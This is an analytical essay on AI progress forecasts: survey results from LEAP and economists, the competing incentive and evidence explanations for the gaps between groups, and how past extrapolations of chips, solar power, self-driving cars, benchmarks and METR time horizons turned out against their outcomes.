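The institute scores this question by squared error, so an expert who wants to minimise that error should answer 36%. If the institute scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share the expert considers most likely. The expert's belief about AI is 23% under either scoring rule.

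Probably few respondents worked this out in the middle of a long survey, where the scenarios alone took more than three pages. One superforecaster later admitted answering the simpler question by mistake, and nobody can now tell which question each respondent had in mind.

The institute corrected the wording. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, defended the design, saying that asking about the panel's future verdict gives researchers something they can score. He also said that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, because each rests on several pieces of evidence. Both points are reasonable. The finding that experts expect slower progress than company leaders does not depend on the 23%, and the AGI dates support it separately. titotal suggested asking for the plain probability as well as a question that can be scored.

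Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Respondents who expected almost no progress had no option that matched their view, and the choice of scenarios may have nudged everyone's answers upwards. Murphy and colleagues nonetheless described the slow scenario as a plateau close to current levels.

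### The public, forecasters and experts

LEAP also includes about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. In the first three rounds, the public expected less AI progress than experts in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%. The median expert thought AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by 2030, while the median member of the public said 50%. Murphy and colleagues found that members of the public with good forecasting records in other studies did not systematically expect more or less progress than those with bad ones, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the public's lower forecasts.

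Two questions in the spring 2026 round, both about METR's time horizons, came closest in these surveys to asking whether a performance curve will continue. They used an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. The longest horizon at that rate was 1.5 hours when the survey began.

| Median forecast, April to May 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
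| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, and at the faster recent rate it would take less than a year. All three groups gave later dates. The experts' figure for the end of 2026 matches a seven-month doubling almost exactly, but their date for eight hours implies that horizons would then double only about once every two and a half to three years. The medians come from separate questions, so it may be that no single expert held both views. Still, the typical expert seems to have expected the trend to continue for a few months and then slow sharply.

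The least trained group expected the slowest progress, which is the opposite of what the extrapolation explanation predicts. This would fit exponential growth bias, but it would also fit people who hadn't heard of METR and guessed cautiously. Their near-term forecasts were soon out of date, since METR measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. In Meikle's 2017 study, by contrast, lay people named slightly earlier dates for human-level AI than experts did.

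Superforecasters are useful here because most have no special training in AI and no obvious financial stake in it. In 2025 their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' 69% of the time, and when the two groups differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. By spring 2026 their forecast date for the eight-hour horizon was two years earlier than the experts', and their date for AGI, 2047, was three years earlier. They had also changed their minds more about how important AI would be by 2040, which the institute asked twice, using a ten-point scale that ranks electricity as an 8 and agriculture as a 9. Over nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

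The pattern partly supports the evidence explanation. People who are skilled at weighing evidence, and who gain little if AI companies prosper, came to expect more from AI during a year of rapid progress. They may also have changed their views because they read the same experts as everyone else.

### Economists and AI insiders

AI insiders and economists seem further apart than any other groups in the panel. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary, cites published forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Many readers would suspect that financial incentives explain the gap, because high forecasts suit the companies. The gap could also arise because the groups disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI would do to an economy.

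*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a draft by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), compares estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. They include two from spring 2023, one of 1.5 percentage points by Goldman Sachs and one of 2.8 points by three academic economists. Cunningham thinks the forecasters mostly share the same economic logic and differ over whether transformative AI will arrive. Someone who assumes that AI will soon do nearly all work and someone who assumes a modest improvement on current chatbots can use the same model and get very different growth rates.

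For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 from AI policy organisations, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Each person gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy in each case. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, with the middle half of their answers between 7% and 20%. For the company and policy staff, whom Karger and colleagues mostly treat as one group, the middle half ran from 5% to 20%. The public gave rapid progress 18%, more than the economists, although the public in LEAP expected less on most specific questions.

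The groups differed more when everyone assumed rapid AI progress. Under that assumption, the median economist expected the economy to grow 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the median company or policy respondent expected 5.3%. Disagreement within each group was larger than the gap between them, and most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different views of the effects capable AI would have on it.

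Economists give lower numbers partly because they take bottlenecks in production seriously, according to Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. If AI did nine-tenths of the work on a project instantly but people still had to do the last tenth at their old speed, the project would finish ten times faster, and smarter AI could not speed it up any further. An economist who reasons this way can still accept that scaling will continue.

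Karger's team and Cunningham may both be right, because they studied different people. Cunningham compared published forecasts, which come disproportionately from people with something striking to say. Of the 4,866 experts Karger's team contacted, 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. It took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, which is unlikely to have attracted many senior researchers at leading AI companies. For their question on progress, Karger's team also asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so the question has some of the same difficulty that titotal found in LEAP's question.

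### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

Suppose a perfect survey found that 70% of researchers at AI companies believed scaling would continue, compared with 50% at universities. Those percentages alone would not show what caused the gap. It could come from shares and salaries, but it could equally come from people who already believed in scaling taking company jobs, from staff having seen better models than the public has, or from companies and universities teaching different habits of thought.

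Surveying the same people before and after they change jobs would help separate selection from the effect of the job. If the future company researchers had been at 70% as students, and their classmates at 50%, selection would explain the whole gap. If both groups had started at 50%, something about working at the company would have changed the researchers' views. LEAP is due to run for three years and could record such moves, although there may be only a few among its 339 experts. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI reaches more people, and its organisers could invite the same researchers again.

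Comparing employees' views before and after they join a company still can't separate the effect of money from that of knowledge, because new employees get shares and access to unreleased models in the same week. Researchers could separate the two by comparing the survey answers of employees with those of outside safety testers who see the same unreleased models but own no shares. They could also compare employees in similar jobs whose shares differ greatly in value because some joined a year earlier, though the earlier recruits may have believed more strongly in scaling to begin with.

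The cleanest design would assign the financial stake at random, as Mayraz did with wheat prices. The same method would work with METR's chart. A randomly chosen half of a group of machine-learning students would be paid if the longest time horizon a year later was above some value, and the other half if it was below. Any systematic difference between the two halves' forecasts would then have to come from the money, though the payments would be tiny compared with a founder's shares.

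## How the forecasts turned out

If people believe in AI scaling because the evidence for it has been good, forecasts that AI would keep improving should have come true more often than forecasts that it would stall. Old forecasts can test this if the count includes forgotten failures. Other fields are a useful place to start, because people there have been extending curves, and predicting that they would flatten, for much longer.

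### Chips, solar panels, birth rates and aeroplanes

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted ten more years of the same. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion, which makes 25 doublings in 51 years, very close to the rate he forecast in 1975.

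Many people took Moore's law to mean that computers would keep getting faster, and that forecast did worse. Clock speeds rose along with transistor counts until about 2004, then stalled at 3 or 4 gigahertz because faster chips overheated. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helps only with work that a program can divide among them. Transistor counts kept following the trend, but each doubling helped ordinary programs less than before.

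Official projections of solar power were too low. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency's annual report, repeatedly projected that new installations would soon level off, but they kept growing. The world added less than 20 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2010 and around 600 in 2024. The agency calls its projections scenarios based on existing policies, not forecasts, which excuses part of the error. But it also underestimated a feedback loop in which factories learn to make panels more cheaply as they produce more, and lower prices increase sales.

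The United Nations has also repeatedly predicted that the decline in some countries' birth rates was about to slow. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023 before rising slightly. A birth rate can't fall below zero, so the decline had to slow eventually, but forecasts that put the slowdown too early were little help to people planning schools.

Airspeed records climbed through several generations of engine, then leveled off. Each engine type improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The record for a crewed jet aircraft, just over 3,500 km/h, dates from 1976. Someone who knew only the chart would have had no warning that the records would level off, but Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks a smart engineer could have worked out the limit of the last engine type, and a smart economist could have seen that no country would pay for the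 next.

### Remembering the trends that lasted

Alexander chose the solar and birth-rate cases because they are notorious examples of people predicting a bend too early, so the cases can't show how often such forecasts fail. People have mostly forgotten the trends that ended soon after they began, along with those who correctly predicted their end.

A made-up example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose 1,000 trends begin together, and each has a 20% chance of ending in any given year. About 107 of them last ten years. Anyone who studies only those 107 will find that sceptics who forecast the end every year were wrong all ten times. Across all 1,000 trends, the same sceptics make about 4,460 forecasts, and about 893 (20%) are right.

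The extrapolators' record depends on how far ahead they looked. If a trend has an 80% chance of continuing each year, it has only an 11% chance of lasting ten years. A person can therefore have an excellent record of predicting next year's AI and still deserve little trust when predicting the 2030s.

People also remember the forecasters who were right. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a scenario of AI progress up to 2026. The philosopher Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that it has held up surprisingly well. But people still discuss the scenario because it did well, and failed scenarios from 2021 are much harder to find. Contests that fix the questions and collect everyone's answers in advance avoid this problem.

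### Early AI and self-driving cars

Early forecasts of human-level AI did badly. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected machines to be able to do any human work within 20 years. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Over a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like old predictions that had already failed.

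If forecasters in every decade say "about 20 years", their dates contain little information. Shane Legg's forecast was more informative because he kept his date at 2025 for ten years. Many early forecasters did not work from a performance curve, so their failures are better evidence against trusting confident experts than against extrapolation.

Self-driving cars are a harder case for believers in scaling, because the forecasts failed even though the technology kept improving. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020.

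Brin and Musk had large stakes in the technology, so the financial explanation fits them well. They also misjudged how much improvement was still needed. A car that needs human help once every 10,000 miles handles 99.99% of miles alone. That looks almost perfect on a chart, but a typical American owner would still be stranded about once a year. Reducing that to once every 20 years would require a twentyfold cut in the failure rate, which would appear on the chart only as a rise from 99.99% to 99.9995%.

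### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on two tests. MATH uses problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU uses multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, and they did not expect a score of about 50% until 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%. On MMLU they forecast 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%.

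The MATH result came from Minerva, a very large language model that Google had trained further on mathematical text. Minerva scored 33.6% when it answered each question once, and 50.3% when Google had it answer many times and took the most common answer. Even the lower score was far above the forecast, but about a third of the higher score came from taking the most common answer.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts spent months making forecasts and debating them. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, Williams reports, and AI achieved one in July 2025. That result alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes occur. But the institute later looked at four AI tests together and found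 that superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. Both groups had underestimated AI progress on these tests. Betting on slow change serves superforecasters well in geopolitics, but it probably hurt their AI forecasts.

The most elaborate forecast of the period was the biological-anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 at the funder Open Philanthropy. It starts with several estimates of the computing power needed to train a model that can do what a human brain does, then projects when someone could afford that much, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. The median date for AI that transforms the economy was in the early 2050s, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040.

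Nobody can check those dates yet, but the estimate of algorithmic progress already looks much too low. Cotra drew on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computing power needed to reach a given score in image recognition halved every 16 months, a 13-fold reduction in five years. Toby Ord cites an estimate that the requirement for AI has more recently fallen to a third each year, which would be a 243-fold reduction over the same period.

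Alexander and his readers argued in the Astral Codex Ten comments about why the estimate was so low. Alexander defended Cotra by saying that no other study of algorithmic progress existed at the time. One reader suspected that social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted some other input to keep the date respectable. As evidence, the reader pointed out that Cotra attributed the 2022 revision mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events in the world. If the suspicion is right, motivated reasoning made a famous AI forecast too cautious. The suspicion is very hard to test, and another reader warned that guessing at forecasters' motives is easy to justify and often misleading.

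### Declared walls

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. Scores on the MATH benchmark jumped that June, and OpenAI released GPT-4 the following March. In November 2024, news that OpenAI's Orion model was disappointing led people to declare that AI had hit another wall. Within months, reasoning models such as o3 were raising scores again.

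The third claim that AI had hit a wall came in August 2025, after the release of GPT-5. Wilkins wrote in the Futurism article *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI* that "the tech really isn't getting better". The article quotes Marcus as saying that he did not hear many companies call 2025 models a lot more useful than 2024 ones, despite their better test scores. But GPT-5's time horizon was somewhat above METR's long-run trend. The software developer Willison (2026) later described November 2025 as an inflection point, when models could suddenly handle much harder coding problems.

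Some enthusiasts had expected too much progress by the same summer. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported having seen fairly compelling arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 before that, so progress had sped up but there had been no sudden jump. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours when it came out about six months later.

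In 2025, simple extrapolation was more accurate than predictions of a plateau or a sudden jump, but it underestimated progress in 2026. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, it would have reached about ten hours by November 2026. If it had doubled every four months, the pace seen since 2024, it would have reached about 31 hours. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is about one working week, or 40 hours, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

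The people who said scaling had hit a wall deserve more credit for their claims about pretraining. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which summarizes figures that OpenAI's chief scientist published in November. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token is e^(−loss), so it rose from 37% to 40% between the two models. It then barely changed until after GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

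Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt in 2023 that AI technology had reached a plateau. This was nearly true of OpenAI's pretraining loss over the next two years, but its models' capabilities improved considerably during that time.

### Larger training runs and new methods

AI kept improving for different reasons at different times. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, it mostly improved how it trained and used models after pretraining, above all by teaching them to reason. This pattern is more like the history of airspeed than that of solar power, because a new method arrived before the old one's limits showed on the chart. An engineer who looked only at pretraining in 2023 might reasonably have predicted a plateau and been wrong.

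Progress on one of Epoch AI's four measures of AI ability did not speed up when reasoning models appeared. One possible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that new methods help most where developers apply them. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on the conditions in the coding test behind that measure.

Even in pretraining, some gains come from better data and model design rather than bigger runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the public training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. On ten fairly easy tests, better data improved scores as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power would have, and better model design as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two effects multiply, they equal about a 44-fold increase over six years, or slightly less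 than a doubling each year. The largest experiment used about 1/30,000 of the computing power used to train GPT-3, so the balance between the two may be different in large companies' training runs.

Cotra and Denain date the sevenfold speed-up in OpenAI's pretraining progress to February 2026. In December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

A reader who extends OpenAI's steep new line assumes that the pace of 2026 is normal. gw (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research in a few months. If so, the pace should be averaged over the flat years and the steep months. The two slopes that Cotra and Denain fitted imply an average fall of about 0.05 a year between GPT-4's release and November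 2026, roughly twice the slow pace and a third of the fast one. gw's explanation is plausible, and it would also mean that progress was flat because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining, not because scaling had stopped working.

The break in OpenAI's loss curve does not appear in two broad indexes of ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it would not capture such differences.

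Pachocki has in effect made a new forecast from the loss curve. According to overfeed.news, he links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability of the correct token is about 50%. If loss kept falling at its 2026 pace, it would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. Outsiders could check that part of the forecast if OpenAI keeps publishing its figures. It would be much harder to judge whether the new abilities are transformative. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

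### Insiders who expected too much and too little

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later that may have been true of some teams at Anthropic, but it was far from true of the software industry. According to tokenfeed's *OpenAI's chief scientist finds AI's pace surprisingly slow, promises to fix that*, Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow" at the launch of GPT-5.5 in 2026, so he had presumably expected it to be faster.

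A few months later, his OpenAI colleague Noam Brown told an interviewer that they never wanted to underestimate the AI again (Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*). Two researchers at the same company, with similar interests and access to the same models, were surprised in opposite directions within a year. A financial stake can't easily explain why Brown underestimated the AI, because it should have made him overestimate it.

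*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, says that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. This fits test scores since 2021 fairly well but fits self-driving cars and Amodei's forecast about code poorly. Those depended on both what the technology could do and what companies and customers would do with it.

### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within two years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median dates were somewhat later. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents were improving faster than he and his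 colleagues had expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They infer from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%.

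If METR is right, forecasters known for extreme predictions had underestimated the pace. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and the forecasters' new dates depend heavily on this one estimate about one company. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but dates that move by a year or more within a few months are not precise.

In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) gave a less dramatic reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun two years earlier. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company may therefore have had a single boost from the same method, with Anthropic's coming later. If so, the doubling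 at Anthropic need not lead to another. However, METR's staff had spent three months inside Anthropic and had evidence about how its researchers used AI that outsiders could not get from public scores.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, shortened his forecast that autumn. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve problems from a high-school competition. They won Olympiad gold in 2025, and in 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

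Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, because researchers can test whether a new training recipe improves models, and much progress comes from patiently combining existing ideas. Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities, and that AI companies need theory much less than mathematicians do.

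Patel changed position after results in mathematics beat earlier expectations, which fits well with the explanation that evidence drove the change. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel recalls spending the previous year and a half arguing that models' weak ability to learn limited their usefulness at work. The podcast's sponsors in September included a product of Elon Musk's company xAI, but sponsorship would not explain why the change followed the mathematics results. Extending those results to AI research is still an argument by analogy that nobody has been able to check.

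Results from ordinary work are less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and marked the results by hand. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Benchmark curves therefore don't always show large differences in how useful models are.

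In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser predicted that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon by mid-2026, and it did so well before then. He also predicted that AI would match experts in many industries by the end of 2026. That looks doubtful on Epoch's evidence, though one research group's tasks aren't enough to settle the question for whole industries.

Williams makes much the same distinction. He considers three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. He thinks the enthusiasts are right about the direction of these changes, and that the best sceptical arguments concern only their speed and scale. AI might accelerate its own development more gradually than the enthusiasts expect, have more uneven abilities, and change society more slowly. He does not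 think any of these arguments is decisive.

The forecasting record supports Williams about the direction of AI progress. Whether it also does so about speed depends on what people were forecasting. Forecasters who predicted test scores after 2021 mostly expected too little progress, so their record gives sceptics no reason to expect slower progress on tests. Those who predicted what AI would do in the world, such as driving cars or writing nearly all software, more often expected too much.

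The next forecasts can be checked soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence in 2027. The researcher Ege Erdil thinks there is about a 20% chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029, and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
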